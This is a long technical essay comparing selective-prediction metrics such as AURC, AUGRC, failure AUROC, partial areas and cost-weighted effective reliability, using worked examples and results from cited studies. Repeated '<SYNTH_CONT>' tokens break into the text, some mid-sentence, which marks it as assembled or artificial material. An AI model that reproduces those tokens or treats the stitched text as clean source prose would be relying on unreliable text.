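Franc and colleagues had already used the sum behind AUGRC as a training loss, called SELE, because they wanted a stand-in for AURC that was easier to optimize. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) argues that the stand-in is unnecessary because AURC itself is just as easy to optimize.

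For right-or-wrong answers, Traub and colleagues derive

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2 .$$

Here acc is the accuracy at full coverage. $\text{AUROC}_f$, the failure AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

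To see where the two terms come from, pick two cases at random and use the confidence of case 2 as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the system answers case 1 and gets it wrong. This can happen in two ways:

- Case 1 is wrong and case 2 is right, which has probability $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$, and the score puts them in the wrong order, which has probability $1 - \text{AUROC}_f$. A better ranking reduces this term.
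- Both cases are wrong, which has probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$, and case 1 is the more confident of the two, which happens half the time. No ranking can reduce this term, so it is the AUGRC of a perfect score.

System A has 84 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and 18 of them are in the wrong order, so each of the two terms is 0.045. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that two random cases are both failures or that one is a failure with more confidence than the non-failure, but that probability is twice AUGRC. For example, if every answer is wrong, the probability is 1 and AUGRC is 0.5.

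They also list five requirements for a whole-curve measure. It should respond to both accuracy and ranking, and improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same. It should measure ranking quality by how far the order is from the best one, as AUROC does. It should work with any confidence score, and with measures of error other than right or wrong. They judge that AUGRC meets all five, while AURC fails the requirements on improvement and ranking quality.

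These two failures depend on judging ranking by AUROC. AURC always improves when a wrong answer swaps places with a right answer ranked below it, so it rewards better ranking in the ordinary sense. If a measure must agree with AUROC at equal accuracy, one very close to AUGRC is bound to come out best.

The conceptual argument also proves less than it seems to. Since generalized risk is coverage times selective risk,

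$$\text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 C\,R(C)\,dC = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 2C\,R(C)\,dC .$$

AUGRC is therefore half of a weighted average of selective risk, with weights proportional to coverage. The disagreement with AURC is about the weights, not about whether selective risk can be averaged at all. If the weights are read as the distribution of coverages chosen by Franc and colleagues' random user, only a quarter of AUGRC's users choose a coverage below 50%, compared with half of AURC's, and only 1% choose one below 10%. These users are still hypothetical, but they look more like real ones, which seems a better reason to prefer AUGRC.

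### How much one error counts

Take an error at rank $t$ in a list of $n$ answers. It is among the top $k$ answers for every $k$ from $t$ to $n$, and it adds $1/k$ to the selective risk each time. Averaging over all $n$ operating points gives its contribution to AURC:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k} .$$

The same error adds $1/n$ to the generalized risk at each of the $n - t + 1$ operating points that include it, so its contribution to AUGRC is

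$$\frac{n-t+1}{n^2} .$$

(Traub and colleagues' appendix has $n-t-1$ in the numerator, which must be a slip, since an error at rank 1 is included at all $n$ operating points.)

Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which subtracts $1/(2n^2)$ per error and makes the AUGRC formula exact on a finite test set. For system A, this lowers the result from 0.0975 to 0.090. The choice can't change a comparison between systems with the same number of errors on the same test set, but Kuboyama notes that it can change other comparisons.

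Zhou and colleagues show that on a large test set, an error that enters at coverage $c$ has weight $-\ln c$ in AURC. In AUGRC, the same error has weight $1 - c$. The table doubles the AUGRC weights so that both columns average 1 over all positions.

| Coverage at which the error enters | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 1.50 |
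| 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Compared with AUGRC, AURC gives more weight to errors in roughly the most confident fifth of answers and less to errors in the rest. AURC's weights also have no upper limit. With 10,000 answers, an error at rank 1 counts 14 times as much as one at rank 5,000 in AURC, and twice as much in AUGRC.

AURC can differ between two lists of answers that have the same accuracy and AUGRC. For example, two lists of ten answers, ranked from most to least confident, each contain two errors, at ranks 1 and 10 in the first list and ranks 5 and 6 in the second. Accuracy is 80% in both, and half of the right-wrong pairs are in the wrong order in both, so AUGRC is the same. AURC is 0.30 for the first list and 0.15 for the second.

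Whether this counts against AURC depends on the user. At 40% coverage, the list with errors in the middle is much better, with no errors in four answers compared with one. At 60% coverage it's worse, with two errors in six answers compared with one.

A more practical problem is that the low-coverage end of the curve is estimated from the fewest predictions. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025), which calls AURC a recommended measure, warns that part of the curve may be missing as coverage approaches zero because of convergence problems. Some confident errors may not be true errors. Traub and colleagues examined the most confident failures of two scores on CIFAR-10 and found images that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled. A measure that gives the most confident predictions the largest weights will therefore partly reflect labeling errors.

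### What AUGRC adds to AUROC

Researchers haven't settled on either AURC or AUGRC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both, while Kuboyama uses only AUGRC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) keeps AURC as a measure of ranking across all thresholds. Zhou and colleagues summarize Traub and colleagues' criticism of AURC but still build their estimators for it.

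*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, raises an objection to AUGRC. It compares two confidence scores computed from the same predictor's output, so the accuracy is identical for both. By the formula, AUGRC is then a fixed multiple of $1 - \text{AUROC}_f$ plus a constant, so the two measures must rank the scores in the same order. The paper confirms the formula on its own runs to within $10^{-5}$ and does not present AUGRC as an independent check.

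This is correct, and it applies to any comparison of confidence scores on a fixed predictor. AUGRC adds information only when accuracy differs too, because it then sets how much accuracy counts relative to ranking. For a system with 95% accuracy and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 0.9, the derivatives of the formula show that gaining one point of accuracy lowers AUGRC as much as gaining about three points of $\text{AUROC}_f$. At 70% accuracy and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 0.8, the equivalent gain is about 1.8 points. These ratios follow from the weights on coverage, so they suit a particular user only as well as those weights do.

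Galil and colleagues prefer a measure that excludes accuracy. They point out that if a new method improves AURC, a developer can't tell whether the confidence score or the predictor got better. They use AUROC, along with coverage at a required accuracy, to compare 523 ImageNet models of very different accuracy. Traub and colleagues object that AUROC ignores how good the predictor is, and that the choice of confidence score often also affects the predictor. Reporting accuracy and AUROC separately would address both concerns, but it doesn't identify a single best system.

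### Settings nobody would use

People who prefer operating points object that most of the average comes from settings their users would never choose. Galil and colleagues give an example with two models that predict stock prices. One is right 95% of the time but has the same confidence in every prediction. The other is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who can skip trades should use the second model and act only when the confidence is 0.6. Yet the first model scores better on both AURC (0.05 against 0.23) and AUGRC (0.025 against 0.18), because it has the lower selective risk at every coverage above about 42%. The investor would use the second model at 40% coverage, where it makes no errors.

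They found a real case among the ImageNet models. EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it can't exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%.

An area can also hide a weakness at the one setting that matters. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a policy can lead at 50% to 70% coverage, fall behind at 80% and still have a favourable area, and reports that this happened in one of its experiments. The paper's earlier description of a policy with a low area as "consistently safe regardless of the chosen coverage threshold" therefore does not always hold.

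Comparing areas also takes more labels than comparing risk at a fixed coverage. Kuboyama asked how many test labels are needed to be certain which candidate would have the lowest AUGRC on the full test set. For confidence scores on pretrained image classifiers, it took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels, or 50% to 67% if a difference of 0.0005 was acceptable. Comparing the risk of two scores at 70% coverage on the same predictor takes labels only for the cases that one score accepts and the other rejects.

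### Averaging over part of the curve

An obvious compromise is to average only over coverages that somebody might use. Galil and colleagues define this for a set $\mathcal{C}$ of required coverages:

$$\text{AURC}_{\mathcal{C}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} R(c).$$

Traub and colleagues likewise suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some range of risk or coverage is irrelevant.

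Leaving out the low coverages also addresses much of the complaint about confident errors. In a partial AURC from 50% to 90% coverage, every error in the more confident half of the list has the same weight, 1.47 on the scale of the table above, because it is already counted when the range begins. An error that enters at 75% coverage has a weight of 0.46, and one that enters after 90% has none.

But to choose the range, developers need the knowledge about users that they were supposed to lack. Someone who averages from 50% to 90% coverage is making a claim about what users need, just as someone who reports the risk at 70% is, though a less specific one. As the range narrows, the partial area approaches the risk at a fixed coverage. If developers can name a plausible range, they could also report the risk at three or four points within it, and users could read off the nearest one.

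The range can also determine whether a claim holds. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a result about a confidence signal based on whether entropy, a measure of uncertainty, changes in only one direction throughout a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The original paper had claimed that this signal beat all simple alternatives. It had reported an area without stating the range, so the reproduction computed the area both over the whole curve and up to 73.7% coverage. The general claim failed both times. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the claim held when the area stopped at 73.7% coverage but not when it covered the whole curve.

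## The case for putting a price on errors

Suppose the clinic has worked out that, compared with sending a scan to a radiologist, a right answer from the system saves 10 minutes of staff time and a wrong one does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes. An error is then 100 times as bad as a right answer is good. People who favour weighting errors this way argue that this ratio is what matters, because it determines which scans the system should answer and lets the clinic compare two systems even if they differ in both coverage and error rate.

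### When an answer is worth giving

Give a right answer a credit of 1, a wrong answer a penalty of $c$ and an abstention a score of 0. If the system's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from giving it is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-c) = p - c(1-p).$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

| Price of an error, $c$ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Chance of error must be below |
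|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.99% |

In the earlier example, half of the cases have a 2% chance of error, 30% have a 10% chance and 20% have a 40% chance. The system should answer every case at $c = 1$, only the safest half at $c = 10$, and none at $c = 100$.

Chow's version of the rule uses losses instead of credits. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, $\varepsilon$ for a rejection and 0 for a right answer. The average loss from answering is then $1-p$, so the system should answer when $1-p < \varepsilon$. The two versions agree if $\varepsilon = 1/(1+c)$. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, apply Chow's rule to quantum measurements. They point out that if $\varepsilon = 0$, rejecting everything is as good as any other policy. They also point out that if there are only two possible answers and $\varepsilon \ge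 1/2$, rejecting never helps, because the more likely answer is right at least half of the time.

Recent papers on language models write the same rule differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One of the prompts in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) scores an abstention as a fraction $t$ of a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong one. Adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, but it does change the totals. With $\tau = 0.85$, which corresponds to $c \approx 5.7$, a right answer scores only 0.15, so these totals are not comparable with scores that give it a full point.

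Franc and colleagues show that a price is simpler to apply than an error ceiling or a required coverage. The cut-off on the chance of error is $\varepsilon$, whatever the mix of easy and hard cases, and the system needs no coin toss at the cut-off because answering and abstaining are equally good there. But the system does need a trustworthy estimate of $p$. If its confidence scores only rank the cases, the operator has to try different thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the best total.

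### Effective reliability

Whitehead and colleagues turned this into a score for visual question answering, which they called effective reliability. For each question $x$,

$$\Phi_c(x) = \begin{cases} \text{Acc}(x) & \text{if the system answers and } \text{Acc}(x) > 0, \\ -c & \text{if the system answers and } \text{Acc}(x) = 0, \\ 0 & \text{if it abstains,} \end{cases}$$

where $\text{Acc}(x)$ is the credit the answer earns for matching the human answers. The system's score, $\Phi_c$, is the average over all questions. A system that abstains exactly when its answer would earn no credit scores its ordinary accuracy, whatever the price.

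Whitehead and colleagues proposed the score mainly because risk and coverage trade off against each other, which makes models hard to compare without a single number. Choosing thresholds on held-out data makes this harder. When they did so for two confidence scores with the same error ceiling, the actual risks on the test questions differed slightly, so the coverages were no longer comparable. Risk and coverage alone can't show whether a system that answers more questions at a slightly higher risk is better than its rival, but a score with a fixed penalty for errors can. Dancette and colleagues add that this matters most when the test questions are of a new kind, because thresholds transfer badly to them.

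The table shows results for two of the four models. For each penalty for errors, Whitehead and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best on held-out questions, then applied it to the test questions.

| Model and score | $c=1$: score (coverage, risk) | $c=10$: score (coverage, risk) | $c=100$: score (coverage, risk) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViLBERT, always answers | 42.91 (100, 32.49) | −178.51 (100, 32.49) | −2392.75 (100, 32.49) |
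| ViLBERT, softmax | 51.50 (79.92, 21.15) | 17.94 (34.50, 6.45) | 1.67 (10.18, 1.36) |
| ViLBERT, Selector | 51.78 (77.33, 19.88) | 20.90 (34.56, 5.91) | 5.38 (11.03, 0.97) |
| CLIP-ViL, always answers | 47.68 (100, 29.99) | −153.27 (100, 29.99) | −2162.82 (100, 29.99) |
| CLIP-ViL, softmax | 54.77 (81.98, 19.84) | 21.93 (38.47, 5.93) | 2.82 (7.27, 0.98) |
| CLIP-ViL, Selector | 55.47 (79.09, 18.18) | 25.93 (39.55, 5.41) | 8.00 (11.37, 0.60) |

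*All figures in per cent, from Whitehead and colleagues.*

Raising the price of an error, $c$, makes the systems answer fewer questions, with lower risk. Across all four models and every confidence score tested, the systems that could abstain answered 74% to 82% of the questions at $c=1$, with risks of 18% to 22%. At $c=100$ they answered 5% to 11%, with risks of 0.6% to 1.4%.

When they answered every question, all four models had positive scores at $c=1$ and heavily negative ones at $c=10$ and $c=100$. CLIP-ViL's accuracy is 70.01% and 22.33% of its answers earn no credit, so its score without abstention is $70.01 - 22.33c$. This falls below zero when $c$ exceeds about 3.1. The score of Pythia, the least accurate model, reaches zero at about 2.3. Above those values, a user would be better off with a system that never answered.

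The softmax results at $c=100$ illustrate the comparison problem. ViLBERT answers more questions than CLIP-ViL but at a higher risk, so neither is better on both measures. CLIP-ViL has the higher score, 2.82 against 1.67, but the evidence for its lead is weak. Its score is an average, and it scored only 1.32 in the single run that Whitehead and colleagues used to check the labels. That check implies that ViLBERT's score includes penalties for about 89 wrong answers among 106,000 questions, and a chance difference of nine would change the score by nearly a point.

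A high penalty also increases the effect of labelling mistakes. If $c=100$, one right answer marked wrong cancels the credit from 100 others. Whitehead and colleagues therefore checked the penalised answers by hand and found that about 93% really were wrong. Correcting the rest raised CLIP-ViL's score with the Selector from 8.74 to 9.31 in that run, and the order of the confidence scores didn't change for any model.

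The treatment of partly right answers is more debatable. An answer that matches only one person in ten counts as 0.7 of an error under a 1% error ceiling, but this score doesn't penalize it, even at $c=100$. This is why ViLBERT's softmax score can be positive at $c=100$ with a risk of 1.36%, although the break-even risk would be 0.99% if every answer were either fully right or fully wrong. The score suits a user who benefits from a partly right answer, but it's too lenient for a blind person who can't tell that nine out of ten people would have said something else.

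By 2023, Dancette and colleagues had raised the best score at $c=100$ to 18.78, with a model whose accuracy was 77.79%. Because of errors and unnecessary abstentions, the system still scored about three-quarters less than it would have with perfect abstention.

### Scoring models that decide for themselves

Effective reliability doesn't require a confidence score, so once errors have a price, it can score a language model that either answers or says "I don't know". Such a model has one coverage and one error rate, and nobody can draw its risk-coverage curve without a way to change how often it answers. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) raise a similar difficulty in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*. For older classifiers that have rejection built in, each point on the curve may require retraining the classifier.

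Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, used effective reliability to test a new way of generating answers to questions about images. Their method modifies contrastive decoding, which corrects a model's answer by comparing its predictions for the real image with those for a distorted or missing one. This correction tends to suppress abstentions, so they changed it to preserve the effect of an instruction to abstain. Their main measure gives credit for abstaining on questions that have no answer, which could favour a method designed to abstain more. Effective reliability gives no such credit, but both versions of the new method still beat ordinary contrastive decoding on all nine models, with penalties of 1, 10 and 100 for a wrong answer. The test used 512 questions from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people.

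Many of these improvements are from a very bad score to a less bad one. For the five models with detailed results, eight of the ten new scores at $c=1$ are negative, so a user who considers an error as bad as a right answer is good would do better with no system. These are small open models, and a third of the questions are unanswerable. Qwen3-VL has the best result. When it answers normally, it earns 37.52% of the credit for its answers and has an effective reliability of −6.62%. With one of the new methods, it earns 27.64% of the credit, but its effective reliability rises to 4.98%. An accuracy ranking would favour the normal version, even though its effective reliability is negative.

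*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting scores over a range of prices for an error. At price $c$, a system beats one that never answers exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds $c/(1+c)$, so readers can see the price at which each model stops being worth consulting. The paper accepts that a system that always abstains can rank first at a high price, but only if no model is accurate enough to be useful at that price.

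An evaluator also has to decide whether to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before answering, sets a penalty of 4, which implies that a product should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, so its scores show how cautious they are as sold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) states the penalty in the prompt, including a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, and asks 11 leading models to maximise their expected reward.

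A low score on the second kind of test can mean that the model's estimate of its chance of being right is poor, or that the estimate is good but the model answers when it should decline. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tried to separate these two causes. As the stated penalty rose, models kept answering and their average scores became strongly negative. The researchers then applied the optimal rule to each model's stated confidence instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. This improved the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, so at least part of the loss came from failing to act on a usable estimate.

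### The price behind an operating point

If every answer is either right or wrong, the score is the share of cases answered rightly minus $c$ times the share answered wrongly. With coverage $\phi$ and answered errors $G$ as a share of all cases,

$$\Phi_c = (\phi - G) - cG = \phi - (1+c)\,G .$$

Plot $G$ against $\phi$, as for AUGRC. Answering slightly more cases raises the score as long as the curve's slope is below $1/(1+c)$, so the best operating point is where

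$$\frac{dG}{d\phi} = \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

The slope is the error rate among the cases that a slightly lower threshold would admit. An operator who stops at a slope of $s$ therefore acts as if the price of an error were $c = 1/s - 1$. Combes and Ferrie restate an equivalent result of Chow's, that the slope of the error-reject curve equals the rejection threshold, apart from its sign.

With few cases, the curve moves in steps, so an operating point implies a range of prices instead of a single one. At price $c$, a system that answers $k$ of 20 cases and gets $e$ wrong scores $(k - (1+c)e)/20$. The table gives the best scores that systems A and B can reach at three prices, with thresholds chosen using the same 20 answers.

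| Price of an error | A: best coverage | A: score | B: best coverage | B: score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70%, 80% or 90% | 0.50 | 85% or 95% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 55% or 70% | 0.40 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.15 | 40% | 0.40 |

System A is better when the price of an error is between 0 and 2, and system B is better at any higher price. B's eight most confident answers are all correct, so it can keep a score of 0.40 however high the price goes. A can avoid its error at rank 4 only by also declining every case ranked below it, and once the price passes 7, it does best by answering only its top three cases.

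For A, 70% coverage is the best choice only at prices from 1 to 2. A clinic that runs A at 70% coverage is treating an error as at most twice as bad as a right answer is good, far below the ratio of 100 at the start of this section. For B, 70% coverage is not the best choice at any price, because its next three answers are all right and it would gain by giving them too.

### If nobody can name the price

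The usual objection is that nobody knows what $c$ should be. Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver shows how hard it can be to choose. Some errors would cause a scratch and others a death, and how bad an unnecessary handover is depends on whether the driver is awake. A single price has to average over these differences. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that the price could differ between classes of error, but then somebody has to set several prices. Condessa and colleagues agree that a known cost function is the ideal measure, but they developed their own measures because designing a cost function for every problem may not be feasible.

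However, an error ceiling still implies a price on errors. In the example with three groups of cases, a company with a 10% ceiling answers some cases that have a 40% chance of error, which implies a price of 1.5 by the slope formula. If the riskiest group becomes harder, with an 80% chance of error, the safer groups have few enough errors that the company can still answer 29% of the riskiest group and keep its average error rate at exactly 10%. The implied price falls to 0.25, so the company is now acting as if an error were only a quarter as bad as a right answer is good, even though its contract hasn't changed and the harm from an error probably hasn't either.

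I don't find it plausible that anyone who chose the ceiling meant to make that change.

 A fixed ceiling simply becomes more tolerant of bad answers as the rest of the workload gets safer.

A buyer can also choose without naming an exact price. Condessa and colleagues show that any two operating points divide the possible prices into those at which one is better and those at which the other is. A at 55% coverage gives 11 answers with one error, while B at 40% gives eight answers with none. A therefore gives two more right answers and one more wrong one, which is worthwhile only if the price of an error is below 2. The buyer only has to decide whether an error is more or less than twice as bad as a right answer is good, which is easy when the error is a missed tumour.

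Some comparisons don't depend on the price. If two systems answer the same number of cases, or give the same number of right answers, the one with fewer errors is better. If they make the same number of errors, the one with more right answers is better.

A measure may include a penalty for errors without stating it. Classification quality, one of Condessa and colleagues' measures, is the share of cases in which the system either answers correctly or rejects a prediction that would have been wrong. For a fixed predictor, this equals the score at $c=1$ plus the predictor's error rate at full coverage, so anyone who uses it to choose a threshold is treating an error as exactly as bad as a right answer is good.

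Pricing works less well when the operator can't act on the price. At $c=100$, the clinic should let A answer only 15% of its 1,000 daily scans, which would leave 850 for radiologists who can read only 300. The clinic has to run the system at 70% coverage whatever it thinks an error costs, so it should choose between A and B by their risk at that coverage. The price is still useful for deciding whether to hire more radiologists.

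## Whether the choice of metric changes which system wins

Systems A and B have the same accuracy, and each beats the other on three of these six measures.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Risk at 40% coverage | 12.5% | 0% | B |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 18.75% | 25% | A |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 15% | 40% | B |
| Coverage at 10% risk | 55% | 40% | A |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.138 | B |
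| AUGRC | 0.0975 | 0.105 | A |

A makes its confident mistake at 20% coverage, so B has the lower risk from there until the curves meet again at 45%. From 45% on, A does at least as well as B. This explains the first two rows.

After the mistake at rank 4, A's curve never drops below 9.1%, so B has more coverage at every error ceiling below that. A has more from 9.1% up to 26.3%, where the two systems start to tie.

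AURC and AUGRC rank A and B differently because they give different weights to the gaps between the curves. B leads at five of the 20 operating points, by 17.7 percentage points on average, and A leads at seven, by 8.5 points on average. AURC adds up these gaps, which puts B ahead. AUGRC counts errors instead of error rates. B then leads by one error at each of its five points, and A leads by one error at six points and by two at the seventh, which puts A ahead.

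Twenty answers are far too few for choosing between real systems. Such reversals would matter in practice only if they occurred on real test sets and were too large to be explained by chance.

### Thirteen scores under two areas

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three changed on five of the six.

To check whether the result depended on the particular test images, they used the bootstrap, which imitates new test sets by drawing cases from the existing one with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. They drew 500 such sets per dataset, ranked the scores on each set, and then ordered the scores by average rank. Pairwise significance tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, indicated that the order was stable under both measures.

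This evidence is weaker than it seems because the resampled sets all come from one real test set, so they tend to reproduce whatever differences happened to exist there. Treating 500 resamples as 500 observations can make even a tiny difference statistically significant, and drawing 5,000 would make it more significant without adding any images. The result makes it unlikely that the orderings came from drawing too few resamples, but new images could still reorder close competitors. Traub and colleagues advise against picking a single best score from the ranking alone.

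A study of malware detectors, *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025), found much closer agreement. Its rankings by AUGRC and by excess AURC had a Spearman correlation of 0.91, where 1 means identical order. The two findings are compatible, because a correlation describes the whole list and a buyer mostly cares about the top. In a list of 13, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on changes the winner and one of the top three, but the correlation between the old and new orders is still 0.97.

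A few errors can change which system wins, as one pair of systems tested on CIFAR-10 shows. The first system used DeepGamblers, a training method that gives the network an extra output for declining to answer. The second measured the entropy of predictions over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. The first had higher accuracy and a better ranking by failure AUROC, but the second had the better AURC. Traub and colleagues attribute this to how heavily AURC weights a few confident errors. Four of the first system's 446 errors produced the early peaks in its risk curve, up to about 27% coverage.

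### An area against an operating point

Traub and colleagues compared two area metrics, so their benchmark doesn't show how often choosing a system by area would be wrong for a user with a fixed error ceiling. The best evidence on that comes from two ImageNet models that Galil and colleagues evaluated. EfficientNet-V2-XL has the better AURC, but only ViT-B/32-SAM can exceed 95% accuracy.

This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so an error rate of 5% at 50% coverage has a standard error of only about 0.14 points. ViT-B/32-SAM also stays above 95% accuracy at every lower coverage. At a required accuracy of 99%, the best vision transformer answers 47% of the images, and no other type of model answers more than 30%. When a vision transformer and another type of model have similar coverage at 99% accuracy, the transformer is less accurate at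 full coverage.

Across all 523 models, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.03, so there is almost no relationship between how often a model is right and how well it ranks its answers. AURC depends on both, while coverage at a strict error ceiling depends heavily on the ranking of the most confident answers, so the two metrics could easily rank systems differently. How often they do is unclear, because Galil and colleagues chose their pair of models to illustrate the problem and don't report a correlation between AURC and coverage at a required accuracy.

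The choice of metric seems to matter less when the predictor stays the same. *ShiftGuard* compared five confidence scores computed from one network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Its distance score measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from the average for the predicted class.

| Score | AURC | Errors at 50% coverage | at 70% | at 80% | at 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
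| Softmax and entropy | 0.00856 | 8 | 43 | 99 | 282 |
| Entropy | 0.00857 | 8 | 43 | 98 | 281 |
| Softmax | 0.00860 | 8 | 43 | 98 | 283 |
| Softmax, entropy and distance | 0.01357 | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 |
| Distance | 0.01845 | 48 | 157 | 269 | 461 |

Distance ranks last and the three-signal score fourth in every column. Only the order of the top three changes, because of differences of one or two errors. But AURC is a poor guide to how much the choice of score matters at a given coverage. The three-signal score's AURC is nearly 60% higher than entropy's, and at 50% coverage it lets through four times as many errors. At 90% coverage it lets through only five more errors in 9,000 answers, so the choice between the two matters little to an operator who has to run at that coverage.

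Measuring the area under only part of the risk-coverage curve can even produce an exact tie. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* examined an earlier paper that had reported the same AURC, 0.311, for two signals about a language model's reasoning. Both signals put the same 221 of 300 reasoning chains first, but only one ranks the remaining 79. An area that stops at 73.7% coverage can't distinguish the two signals, but the area under the whole curve generally would.

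### How many errors a figure rests on

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a system has a 1% risk at 10% coverage. The system answered 100 questions and got one wrong.

The standard way to put an interval on such a figure is the Clopper-Pearson method, which *ShiftGuard* uses in a one-sided form. With $e$ errors among $k$ answers, the two-sided 95% interval is

$$\Big[\text{Beta}^{-1}(0.025;\ e,\ k-e+1),\ \ \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.975;\ e+1,\ k-e)\Big],$$

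where $\text{Beta}^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the beta distribution, and the lower end is zero if there are no errors. The upper end is the true error rate at which $e$ or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time.

| Questions in the test | Answers at 10% coverage | Errors | 95% interval for the risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
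| 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The same 1,000 questions give a much more precise estimate of risk at a looser setting. At 80% coverage, a risk of 10% means 80 errors in 800 answers, and the interval runs from about 8% to 12%. Systems A and B gave only 16 answers each at 80% coverage, with 3 and 4 errors, so their intervals are 4% to 46% and 7% to 52%.

These intervals are slightly approximate because they treat the answered cases as a fixed sample, but at a fixed coverage the threshold moves a little from one test set to the next.

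Overlapping intervals don't show that two systems are equally good, especially if both were tested on the same data. When two scores rank the same predictor's answers, the errors accepted under both cancel out, so the comparison depends only on errors accepted under one score and rejected under the other. The counts in *ShiftGuard* don't show how many errors entropy and the three-signal score share, but they are enough to work out the minimum and maximum.

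At 50% coverage, the evidence for a real difference is weakest if the two scores have no errors in common, which leaves 34 errors against 8. If the scores were equally good, each of those 42 errors would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to the choice of images. At 90% coverage, the evidence is strongest if the three-signal score lets through all 281 of entropy's errors and five more. Even then, five errors would all fall on the same side about 6% of the time, so the gap wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level. Both calculations concern a single training run, and another run might give different results.

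### Why coverage at a target risk can jump

Coverage at a target risk has no simple formula for a confidence interval, because it depends on where the risk-coverage curve crosses the target. In principle, the evaluator can still use the bootstrap: resample the test cases, sort them by confidence, find the largest coverage that keeps risk within the target, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two systems, the evaluator computes both coverages on each resample and records the difference.

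For system A with a 10% ceiling, the result depends mostly on the error at rank 4. In 36% of resamples that answer is missing, and A's coverage is usually half or more. In 26% it appears at least twice. With two errors, A needs 20 answers to bring the risk down to 10%, so its coverage almost always drops to the answers ranked above the error, around 15%. The coverage values form two clusters with few values between them. An interval that spans both clusters reflects the uncertainty, but its midpoint is one of the less likely values.

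The jumps are smaller on larger test sets, but a flat curve still magnifies them. Near the crossing point,

$$\text{standard error of coverage} \approx \frac{\text{standard error of risk}}{\text{slope of the curve}}.$$

With softmax scores, Whitehead and colleagues' CLIP-ViL covers 6.83% of questions at 1% risk and 34.08% at 5%, so its risk rises by about 0.15 points for each point of coverage. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would answer 68 at 1% risk. The standard error of the risk would be 1.2 points, or about 8 points of coverage, which is more than the coverage itself. On the 106,000 questions they used, the standard error of coverage is roughly 0.8 points, or somewhat less because of partial credit. CLIP-ViL trailed ViLBERT by 0.66 points of coverage at 1% risk, so the choice of questions, as well as variation between training runs, leaves doubt about which system is better.

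When no errors are allowed, a system's coverage depends on how highly it ranks its most confident error. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compares an image classifier called Swin-Tiny with an ensemble that averages its predictions with those of a second model. On 917 images of cervical cells, Swin-Tiny made 31 errors and the ensemble 25, with no significant difference in accuracy. But when cases were ranked from most to least confident, the ensemble could answer 72.8% of them before its first error, and Swin-Tiny 18.3%.

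The ensemble probably ranks its answers better. In Albzour and Lam's five-fold cross-validation, it had the lower AURC in every fold, averaging 0.0022 against 0.0045.

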